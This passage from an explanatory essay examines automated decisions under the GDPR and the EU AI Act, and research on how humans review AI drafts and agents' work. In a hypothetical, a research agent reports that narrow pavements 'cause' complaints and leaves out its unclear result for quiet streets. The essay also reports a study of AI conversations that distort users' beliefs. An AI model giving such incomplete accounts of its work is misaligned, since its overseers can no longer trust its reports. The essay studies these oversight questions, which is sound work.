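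The court's main reason was that SCHUFA and the lender could otherwise split the work so that neither had to explain the decision to OQ. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score were only a preparatory act, OQ couldn't demand this from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything. She might be able to demand it from the lender, but the lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

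The court read article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, so the ruling affects more than OQ's access to information. A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's provision on credit scores was enough, partly because it covered only the use of a score and not its calculation.

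Even where an exception applies, the safeguards include a right to have a human intervene, which is awkward to apply when one company produces the score and another decides on the loan. An employee at SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry about an unpaid bill, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its employees can't explain the score.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) notes that the ruling extended article 22 to companies that supply scores to others. Whether a supplier has made a decision now depends on what its clients do. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below a fixed number. At the second, a loan officer considers the score along with the applicant's savings and job. On the court's reasoning, SCHUFA has decided the first application but probably not the second, although it did the same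 work for both. If the second bank's officers get busier and start following the score, SCHUFA will begin making decisions there too, even though its software hasn't changed and it may not know that the officers' practice has.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, so it didn't have to measure this itself. The Wiesbaden court had already assumed in its question that the lender draws strongly on the score.

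In other cases, somebody will have to measure how much the score affects the decisions, and the refusal rate alone won't be enough. A bank might refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing a score, because the same unpaid bills are in the file, the scores add only seven refusals, but if staff would have refused only 40, the scores add 57. The bank could find out by having staff decide some applications without the score. SCHUFA can't, because it doesn't have the bank's files or staff.

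Lenders may also rely more heavily on bad scores than on good ones. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about insufficient scores. A good score may only get an applicant to the next stage, where someone checks her income. The same system's output could then be the decision itself for applicants with insufficient scores, but only one factor in the decision for everyone else.

The CJEU's test is still better for OQ than one that depends on what somebody was thinking, because a pattern of refusals leaves records that a court can order a bank to produce. But the test fits repeated decisions, like those on loans, much better than a single one. If a judge asks a chatbot once who should win and follows its answer, there is no pattern to examine.

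### A human who only presses the button

*Automation as Delegation of Power*, Carnat's article on AI in European courts, cites 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities for the point that article 22, despite the word "solely", also covers cases where people merely rubber-stamp a system's output. For a bank's refusal to fall outside the article, a person therefore has to do some of the deciding, not just click "refuse" each time or put their name on the letter.

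OQ's case, which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, makes a nominal human reviewer even less useful, because the court applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, and no human at the bank takes part in that calculation. Review by the bank's staff matters only because, if they really weigh other evidence, the bank may no longer be drawing strongly on the score.

This leaves out people whose cases a human did consider, with a machine's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, partly covers them. Carnat writes that people have a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them, even if a human was meaningfully involved. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In her view, it should also describe how free the humans were to override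 the output. That would help the café owner, who wants to know whether the officer could have said yes. But she would have to ask for the explanation, so the right won't help her much unless someone tells her that an AI system was involved. The right also applies only to high-risk systems, and a pavement permit doesn't obviously fall within any of the Act's high-risk areas.

### How the AI Act sorts a judge's paperwork

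The AI Act treats systems in eight listed areas, including the administration of justice, as high-risk unless an exemption applies. Carnat quotes point 8(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that help courts with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to a particular case. This includes much of what a law clerk does.

Article 6(3) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including because they don't materially influence the outcome. To qualify, a system must do one of four limited jobs:

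- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve work that a human has already completed,
- detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or
- prepare material for someone else's assessment.

Here is how these rules would probably treat four things a judge might want from an AI system.

| Artefact | What the system does | Probable category |
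|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Turns recorded speech into text | Not high-risk, as a narrow procedural task |
| Case summary | Selects and condenses material from the file | Unclear, as it is preparatory but may influence the outcome |
| Draft ruling | Applies the law to the facts in text the judge can adopt | High-risk, unless it only improves reasons the judge has already written |
| Recommended outcome | Proposes who should win | High-risk |

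The transcript is the clearest example of an output that is not the decision itself. An error that turns "I didn't see him" into "I did see him" could decide a trial, but the system has no role in interpreting the evidence, and anyone who doubts a line can play the recording.

Summaries are the hardest case to classify. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, describes a system without material influence as one that has no impact on the substance of the decision, and therefore none on its outcome. A summary that leaves out the bar next door does have such an impact, for the reason Roca gave about choosing facts in Church trials. But summarizing is also the obvious example of preparing material for someone else. A sensible reading would exempt a system that indexes the file or extracts dates, and not one that selects which arguments the judge will see.

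In the Argentine robbery case, the program's role in the draft ruling depends on what the judge did first. If he had written the disputed section himself and the program had only tidied it, a European lawyer could say it had improved completed work. If the program had worked out why the defence's objections failed, it would have been applying the law to the facts. The same program can do both within a minute, but the Act mostly classifies a system before any judge has used it, by the purpose its provider (usually the developer) intends.

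The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a careful judge doesn't make a system less risky in law. The law requires human involvement in high-risk systems, but it doesn't change their classification. Under article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, enough human involvement can take a decision outside the rule.

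An AI system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, for example to predict someone's behaviour or economic situation. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a compliance executive who warns that this matters enormously for credit decisions. A company like SCHUFA therefore couldn't claim the exemption by calling its score a preparatory task, just as calling it a preparatory act wouldn't help under *SCHUFA*. A summary that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend would lose the exemption too.

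For other systems, the provider decides whether the exemption applies and documents its reasons. National authorities can reassess that decision later, but nobody outside the company has to check it before a court starts using the system. Carnat worries that systems with real influence on judges might qualify for the exemption this way, and she is probably right about systems that write summaries, because the companies selling them have an incentive to call them preparatory.

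### Chatbots and lawyers' tools

A general-purpose chatbot has no particular intended purpose, so the classification seems to miss the tool that judges are most likely to have on their phones. The Act partly addresses this, because an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. The organisation then has to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, declare that the system meets the rules and register it in an EU database. No judge could do all that before asking a chatbot how to decide a case. Carnat suggests that the duties would fall on the public authority that introduced the system, such as a ministry of justice. That works if the ministry bought the chatbot, but much less well if a judge used a private account without telling anyone.

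*SCHUFA* and this rule both make the category depend on use. In *SCHUFA*, the lender's use of the score places duties on the company that produced it, whereas under the AI Act, a court that uses a chatbot for judging takes on the producer's duties itself. The AI Act's approach is fairer to the producer, who may not know what its customers are doing. But the court probably knows as little about how the chatbot works as OQ's lender knew about how her score was calculated, so it may be unable to explain the output to a losing party.

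The draft guidelines exclude lawyers' tools from the courts category because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. That is reasonable for most briefs, but the judge in *Crinion* built his decision out of the winning lawyer's submissions. If a lawyer's AI system wrote such submissions today and a judge pasted them in, the system would have written most of the ruling and still fall outside the courts category.

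None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for systems in the listed areas, including courts. The guidelines are also still a draft. The Commission published them for comment on 19 May 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) says there is no formal timetable for adopting them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

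### Is influence already delegation?

Carnat's abstract goes further than the AI Act by describing the use of generative AI in judicial decision-making as a de facto delegation of power. Her conclusion says only that it *may* be one. Taken literally, the abstract would mean that a judge who uses a chatbot's help gives away public power, whatever she does with the answer.

If the same standard applies to machines and people, a machine's influence on a decision can't by itself count as delegation. A clerk who picks the precedents for a memo influences the ruling, and lawyers are paid to influence it. Even under *Morgan*, subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence. If influence were delegation, nearly every judge would be delegating all the time, and "delegation" would no longer distinguish a judge who tests a clerk's memo from one who signs it unread.

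Carnat's remedies also fit the cautious version better. She wants judges to understand how AI systems work and to oversee them effectively, so that judges keep the final say instead of just validating a machine's recommendations. These remedies make sense only if a judge can use an AI system and still make the decision.

In a study by Liu and Li of judges in Shenzhen, China, the judges first make an initial decision, a language model then writes reasoning to support it, and the judges revise that reasoning before making the final judgment. The model surely influences the text, and perhaps also how confident the judge feels, but the judge has chosen a result before the model writes anything. The judge delegates the first attempt at justifying that result, and with it the chance to discover, while writing, that it can't be justified.

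A better argument for treating AI differently from a clerk is that a program can influence thousands of cases in the same direction, while a clerk influences only one judge's cases. Carnat begins with a 2008 article in which Danielle Citron argued that automated systems amount to delegations of *rulemaking* power. Suppose a company sells permit software to 300 towns and programs the two-metre guidance as a fixed minimum. Nobody at the company decides any café's application, but wherever officers follow the software's drafts, the exception for quiet streets disappears without a council vote.

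Textbooks and legal databases also influence many judges at once, and Chubut's high court put AI tools in the same category as legal commentary. But a textbook states its view of the law openly, so the losing side can argue against it, and the judge still has to apply it to the case. The permit software applies its rule to each café and produces a finished letter, which may not show that the rule was a choice.

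An attentive officer who knows about the exception can put it back, but only in her own town. Carnat worries that private companies will end up setting such norms, and wants public bodies to use their purchase contracts to prevent it. The council could require the supplier to build in the exception and to flag every application from a quiet street for the officer to decide.

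## Do people who review AI drafts still judge for themselves?

The officer can restore the exception for quiet streets only if she still has an open mind after reading the draft. Researchers first tested whether AI text influences people's judgment by studying people who did their own writing while a machine suggested words.

The researcher Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI writing assistant biased towards one answer. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the people who used the assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also significantly more likely to say that they held the same opinion.

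Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell Tech later ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, on topics such as the death penalty and standardized testing. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. A shift of that size could easily sway someone who was undecided, though it wouldn't reverse a firm opinion.

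Most participants didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views. Naaman told Scientific American that the team warned people about the AI's bias before or after the task, and "nothing helped". A warning at the top of each permit letter that AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't help the officer much either.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people effectively writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. That can't fully explain the shift, because Particle.news reports that opinions changed even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

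These participants had no file to read and no rule to apply, so the officer has more to base a judgment on than they did. But a person who writes with such a tool appears to be doing both the drafting and the judging, and may sincerely believe it.

### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when an AI system is wrong. They gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a puzzle might say that a café table and a chair cost €110 together and the table costs €100 more than the chair. Many people first think the chair costs €10, but it costs €5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

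In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. The 80 per cent figure exaggerates it, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer on their own. The scores allow a better estimate. They fell by about 14 points when the chatbot was wrong, but people consulted it on only 53 per cent of those puzzles. If it affected only the people who consulted it, it lowered their scores by about 27 points. So in perhaps a third of the cases where people followed a wrong answer,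 they would otherwise have been right. By the same calculation, a correct chatbot raised its users' scores by about 46 points.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot had misled them as when it had helped. So an officer who double-checks only the letters she feels unsure about would miss many of the bad ones.

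Hurry doesn't fully explain the effect. In Shaw and Nave's study, people given 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for people with no limit. But when people with the time limit rejected wrong advice, they were more likely than the others to give a different wrong answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persists even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A Roman judge who swore that a case was not clear to him had noticed that he couldn't decide it, but a reviewer who is given a confidently worded draft may never notice that they can't judge it.

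Unlike permit letters, the puzzles each have one right answer, and nobody suffers if a participant gets one wrong. The participants also weren't answerable to anyone. A professional who signs her name might be more careful, but she will also see far more drafts, most of them good, which might make her less careful.

### Handing over decisions in private conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined what people delegate to AI when no experimenter sets the task. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, and Claude models graded the conversations.

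The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments or take over actions that depend on their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" and gave each kind one of four grades. For value judgments and actions, the grades work roughly like this:

| Grade | Value judgments | Actions and texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user work out their own values. | The AI helps clarify goals, or does technical or low-stakes tasks. |
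| Mild | The user occasionally asks for its opinion. | The user asks for input on small decisions, such as whether to send a message now. |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong. | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions. |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to it. | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. |

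The grade doesn't depend only on who wrote the text. The researchers imagine someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft her comment on a plan to clear it. She has delegated only the writing if the draft expresses her position. But if she submits a draft that doesn't, her action no longer matches her values, even though she still knows what she thinks.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe handovers of value judgments and of actions were rarer still, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. To describe typical patterns, the researchers grouped 7,883 conversations with at least moderate handovers of value judgments and 13,172 with at least moderate handovers of actions. If those were all such cases in the sample, they made up about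 0.5 and 0.9 per cent of it. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle included an at least moderate case of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

Users who delegated an action typically asked what to say to a partner or an employer, got a complete script, and apparently used it with few changes. Some came back to say they regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,600. They found no such signs for value judgments.

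Conversation logs don't show what happened before or after the conversation. A user who asks for a break-up message may have thought about it for months, or may discuss it with her sister and never send it. The log would look the same if she had no idea what she wanted and sent the message at once. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a person became more dependent over time. Users who never realize that a message wasn't really theirs won't return to say so. The figure for actual harm is therefore probably too low, though some users graded as moderate may have made up their own minds.

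Claude's grades are approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one grade of a human's, but on the four-grade scale one grade is the difference between mild and moderate. Asking users if they were satisfied wouldn't help, because they gave conversations with at least moderate potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

The study also measures something slightly different from official judgment, since its standard is the user's own values and the licensing officer has to apply the bylaw. An officer who approved every application because she loves outdoor cafés would be acting on her own values but failing to apply the bylaw, which is her job.

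### When AI help improved the review

The Superior Court of Los Angeles gets as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which a creditor can win when the debtor never responds. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's lawyers spend four minutes on each case. An average file has about 55 pages, so to read all of it they would have to read a page roughly every four seconds, which is about the Australian minister's pace in the two visa cases.

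The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request. In 4 per cent, the court should have refused outright, for example because the claim was too old. The researchers had drawn 92 of the 188 at random from all requests, whatever the outcome. Six of those 92 had defects of this kind, and the court had rejected none of the six. Here the comparison for AI-assisted review is a hurried human reviewer who misses a lot.

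The team built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows the passages it relied on. The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned half of the reviewing to students who had the assistant and half to students who didn't. Each student had up to ten minutes per case.

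Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26 per cent faster on the average requirement. They also rejected more of the bad requests. In 18 reviews of cases where the creditor had asked for too much, they caught the problem 17 times, compared with 11 for the other group. In 11 reviews of cases with a fatal defect, they caught it nine times, compared with eight, a difference too small to show much.

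Students working with the assistant didn't simply copy it. On six of the seven requirements, they scored slightly higher than it did alone, although this difference could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes. They also accepted a few that students working alone would have avoided, but they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from these mistakes.

The researchers tested their own tool on students rather than court staff. When a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied. Slower students without the assistant may have let some defects through this way, so part of the assistant's advantage could come from speed rather than better judgment. But the court's staff have less time than the students had, so speed would matter for them too.

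These students probably did better than Shaw and Nave's participants because their assistant was right far more often and showed them where to look. It probably also helped that most of the questions had answers in the file, such as the date of the last payment. In the café case, the assistant could help in the same way with the width of the pavement and the dates of the complaints. But the officer can't learn from a highlighted passage whether 1.8 metres is an *unreasonable* obstruction on a quiet street.

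Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Nielsen and others with 206 law students. Highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut the students' time by 30 per cent without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) similarly argues that AI that organises evidence for inspection may strengthen evaluation, while AI that supplies both a conclusion and its apparent justification may leave less room for independent judgment.

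Judges don't seem to follow every score an AI tool gives them. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That eases the worry that judges will simply defer to the tools, but it is disappointing for anyone who hoped the tools would improve decisions. The finding may not apply to drafts, because a draft supplies the reasons that a judge given only a risk score still has to work out herself.

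The benefits may also depend on what a reviewer knew before using AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, describes a three-month experiment by Autor and others with practising patent lawyers. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. In a later task without it, senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it, but junior lawyers on average did not. The junior lawyers' results were more often either good or poor, perhaps because some had learned from the AI and others had let it do work they needed for practice. Yao also cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Reviewers who rely on good AI drafts may lose some of the skill they need to recognise when to reject one.

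### How a draft can settle the judgment

A draft can influence its reader through the facts it includes. The Los Angeles assistant searches the file and picks either four or ten pages for each question, depending on the requirement. If the page that matters isn't among them, its recommendation may be wrong even if every quotation in it is accurate. The researchers report that this rarely happened while they were developing the tool, and reviewers could always open the full file. In the café example, though, the assistant's phrase "two complaints" gave the officer no reason to open the file.

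The draft also sets a starting point. Suppose the café owner asks for eight tables. If the draft allows three, the officer may think that a little strict and allow four. If it allows seven, she might allow six. She changes the draft in both cases, and may feel each time that she used her own judgment. Psychologists call this pull toward the starting figure anchoring. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* describes how a figure such as "AI content: 87%" might anchor a teacher's view of an essay before she has properly read it.

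Finally, a draft makes it easier to agree than to disagree. The officer can sign the refusal in a few seconds, but she may have to spend half an hour writing a new letter to grant the permit, and then explain to her manager why she departed from the system. The Australian minister had a milder version of this problem, because his staff offered him four options but wrote reasons for only one. The Los Angeles tool avoids it almost entirely, since "satisfied" and "not satisfied" each take one click. This could be another reason the students corrected so many of its mistakes.

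An officer who accepts a draft because rewriting it is too much trouble never finds out whether she could have justified the opposite result in writing.

### Sixty drafts a day

An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer. An officer reviews 60 AI-drafted letters in a seven-hour day, so she has seven minutes for each. If 5 per cent contain a material error, she sees three bad drafts a day. If she catches 60 per cent of them, she misses an average of 1.2 a day, or 264 over 220 working days.

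The table shows how many bad letters she lets through in a seven-hour day as the time per draft and her catch rate vary.

| Time per draft | Drafts per day | Bad drafts | She catches 40% | She catches 60% | She catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 105 | 5.25 | 3.15 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 7 minutes | 60 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 14 minutes | 30 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the officer spends fourteen minutes on each application instead of seven, she handles half as many per day, so the number of bad letters per day halves even if she catches the same share of bad drafts. Each applicant's risk of getting a bad letter stays at 2 per cent. That risk falls only if the extra time helps her catch a larger share. If she caught 80 per cent, for example, the risk would fall to 1 per cent. A council that gives its officers more time should therefore check whether they catch a larger share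 of bad drafts, and not just count the errors.

Even a high catch rate doesn't show that the officer judges for herself. A second program could catch 80 per cent of the errors by comparing every letter with the file, and nobody would say it had exercised her discretion. She might also be good at spotting wrong dates but never question a recommendation.

A deeper problem is that the bylaw sometimes allows either answer. On a quiet street with 1.8 metres left, a reasonable officer could grant the permit or refuse it, so a draft of either decision would contain no error to catch. An officer who always follows the draft in these cases could have a perfect record while letting the system make every choice the bylaw gave her.

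The council could measure this more directly with old files. Half the files, chosen at random, would get a draft that grants the permit, and the other half would get a draft that refuses it. Suppose the officers grant 70 of every 100 applications with a draft approval and 40 of every 100 with a draft refusal. Then the draft determined the result in at least 30 of every 100 cases. The experiments on opinionated assistants make the same kind of comparison between people who got opposite suggestions. Nobody needs to know the right answers to run this test, but it only measures the draft's effect across a group of cases, not whether the officer judged a particular application.

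### Deciding before seeing the draft

The officer could read the file and note her answer before she opens the draft. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people first judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time.

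This looks much better than Shaw and Nave's result, in which participants followed 80 per cent of the wrong answers, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. People can usually form some impression of a face, while someone who opens a chatbot during a puzzle may have no answer of their own. The face study also found that working with a biased AI made people more biased, even though they always answered first.

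Research that Yao reviews also supports the idea. Physicians reflected more critically when a system contradicted their own assessment and more superficially when it agreed with them. A doctor who hasn't made her own assessment can't notice a contradiction. In an advertising experiment, AI drafts made experts' ads worse, while AI feedback on non-experts' own drafts improved their ads.

Deciding before she reads the draft mainly keeps the officer from using the draft as her starting point. It won't help if she bases her decision on the assistant's summary and the summary is wrong. Reading the whole file for all 60 applications would also use up the time the drafts were supposed to save. She could decide first on the applications where the bylaw leaves her a choice, and on a random sample of the rest.

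### Asking for the best opposing draft

The officer could instead ask for two letters, one refusing the permit and one granting it, each as persuasive as possible. Both would then be equally easy to sign, and she would have two starting points instead of one. She also couldn't simply defer to the system, because it would have given her both answers.

None of the experiments described here tested this approach, so the case for it rests on how drafts seem to work. The approach has at least two weaknesses. If the system overlooked the bar next door, both letters will probably treat the complaints as valid. And if the second letter is weak, it may make the first look stronger than it is. The officer would do better to first ask which facts would change the result and where they are in the file, and then read both letters.

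### Planting test errors

The council could slip some deliberately wrong drafts into the officer's pile, tell her afterwards which ones she missed, and make sure none of them reaches an applicant. The closest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment. They paid some participants for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything.

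That is a substantial improvement, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it doesn't show which helped. An officer tested with planted errors would also get feedback on only a few of her letters.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) offers weaker evidence. In the study, 56 engineering students answered questions about short videos and then saw an AI's answers. In 59 per cent of 392 trials, the students said that next time they would use the AI but check its output, and they often said so even when they trusted it highly. Students in the groups that saw deliberately wrong answers were less willing to hand over the task. But the researchers added the errors only for later participants and didn't assign people to groups purely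 at random. They also asked students what they would do, which may differ from what they do when they have many drafts to review and little time.

Planting errors in drafts is a slow way to measure how well an officer reviews them. If the council planted two a week, she would see 50 in about six months. If she caught 30 of those, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent. She would also learn to look for the kinds of error the council plants, such as wrong dates and invented citations, so some test drafts should be accurate in every line but leave out the exception for quiet streets.

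## Who judges when AI agents do research and write software?

Planted errors can test an officer who reviews one letter at a time, because each letter contains only a few decisions. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little human input between them, so it may make dozens of decisions before anyone sees its work. It chooses which sources to read, which comparison to make, how to handle missing data and when to stop. The finished report shows the results of those choices, but usually not the alternatives.

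### One research task, step by step

Suppose the council wonders whether its two-metre guidance is worth keeping, and the officer gives the question to an agent. Half an hour later, the agent returns a two-page report. Over the past year, neighbours made 60 complaints about 40 pavements where café tables leave less than two metres, and 40 complaints about another 40 where they leave more. The report says that narrow gaps cause 50 per cent more complaints and recommends keeping the guidance.

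Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has divided an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks. Envisioning lists the six headings for these tasks as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The council's study is much smaller but includes all six kinds of work.

| Stage | What the agent does | Is it a judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Treats complaints as the measure of harm and leaves out falls | Yes |
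| Design | Compares narrow gaps with wide ones, on busy and quiet streets together | Yes |
| Build | Writes a program that links a complaint to a café if it came from within 20 metres | Yes, though it looks like a technical detail |
| Run | Applies the program to a year of complaints | No |
| Analyze | Tries quiet streets alone, gets an unclear result and stops there | Yes |
| Communicate | Writes that narrow gaps "cause" complaints and doesn't mention the quiet streets | Yes |

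The agent's choice of 20 metres may have distorted the result the most. The program needed a distance, but at 20 metres it also counts complaints about noisy bars. If bars account for 20 of the 60 complaints on the narrow pavements and 4 of the 40 on the wide ones, removing them leaves 40 and 36, and the difference shrinks from 50 per cent to 11 per cent.

The officer could read the report twice without suspecting any of this because, unlike an engineer in responsible charge of a plan, she wasn't there when the agent made its choices.

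She could ask the agent to list its choices, but a long list may be no easier to review than a long file. Even twelve choices with two reasonable options each allow 4,096 versions of the study, and she has seen only one. It would help more to ask which choices might change the recommendation and have the agent repeat the study with those reversed. An agent could do that in about an hour, whereas a human assistant might need a week. Repeating the study won't tell her whether complaints were the right thing to count. They may not be, since a wheelchair user who turns back at the tables may never write to the council.

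### Finding a fact without using it

Repeating a task with one thing changed can also show whether an AI system used a fact it found. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tried this on AI models acting as financial analysts. For each of twelve American companies, they wrote a paragraph of bad news, such as a costly legal settlement or a loan condition the company might soon breach. They put it into a condensed version of the company's annual report and asked a model whether to buy or sell the shares. Then they replaced the paragraph with neutral text of the same length, in five versions, and asked again.

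They call the difference the paragraph's marginal decision influence:

$$\text{influence} = J(\text{bad news}) - \tfrac{1}{5}\left[J(\text{neutral}_1) + \dots + J(\text{neutral}_5)\right]$$

Here *J* is the model's judgment, expressed as its probability of recommending a sale. Averaging five neutral versions matters because almost any change of wording slightly shifts a model's answer.

Liu and Liu then padded the reports with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company, up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In a separate test, they asked the model directly what the report said about the problem.

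The bad news raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points in the shortest reports, which were 2,000 tokens long, and by half a point in reports of 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. Yet at every length the model could state the facts correctly for all twelve companies.

In longer reports, the model's estimates also varied less with the severity of the risk. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each paragraph, from nearly harmless to close to bankruptcy. The worst version moved the probability 23 points further than the mildest in short reports, but only 4 points further in the longest. The model still put 79 per cent of pairs in the right order in the longest reports, compared with 93 per cent in short ones, so its ranking of the risks would have looked quite sensible.

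They found something similar with real disclosures from twenty companies, using a larger model. Removing the disclosure from a short excerpt changed the model's judgment by 3.7 points on average, although chance could just about explain that difference. Removing it from the complete filing did not change the model's judgment, even though the model could find the disclosure in all twenty filings when it was included.

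A citation check would miss this gap because it compares the report's claims with the source. The agent quotes the loan condition accurately from the filing, so the citation passes, but the agent makes the same recommendation it would have made if it had never read about the loan. In the café case, a draft could likewise quote the exception for quiet streets word for word and still refuse the permit, just as it would have if the exception had been ignored.

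The officer could test for this by running the same file with and without the exception. One unchanged result wouldn't prove much, since tables that leave only half a metre are an obstruction on any street. But if removing the exception changed none of the results across fifty borderline cases, she would know that the drafts mentioned it but their conclusions didn't depend on it.

Stronger models did better. The largest of the openly available models still responded to the bad news in full-length reports, by 3.4 points, compared with 10.5 in short ones. A commercial model's response also fell, by about half, but the drop could be due to chance. Liu and Liu call their paper a very preliminary draft, and most of the models they tested are small, so the gap may be much narrower in the best current agents. They didn't test whether human readers would have noticed the problem.

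How the user arranged the work also mattered a great deal. When the main model summarized the report in sections and decided from its own notes, the bad news had no influence even in the shortest reports, because the model had left it out of the notes. Repeating the original paragraph just before the decision did little. In a separate test on the commercial model, extra reasoning time didn't help either. It did help to ask the main model about the specific risk first and put its short answer next to the final question, with the full report still available. The influence of the bad news at 128,000 tokens then rose to 8.5 points.

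That is a large improvement, but 8.5 points is more than twice the effect the same paragraph had in a short report with no such prompt, and nobody knows whether 8.5 is the right weight. Someone also has to choose which risk to ask about, and so decide what is material before the agent begins. The officer keeps that part of the judgment if she asks every time about the exception for quiet streets, but not if the agent also chooses the questions.

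### Twice as much code, and who reads it

Software companies keep unusually good records of delegated work because they log each proposed change to their code. A developer submits the change as a "pull request", and colleagues normally review it before someone merges it into the product or closes it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. After allowing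 for other changes at the company, the researchers estimate that AI made each developer about 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

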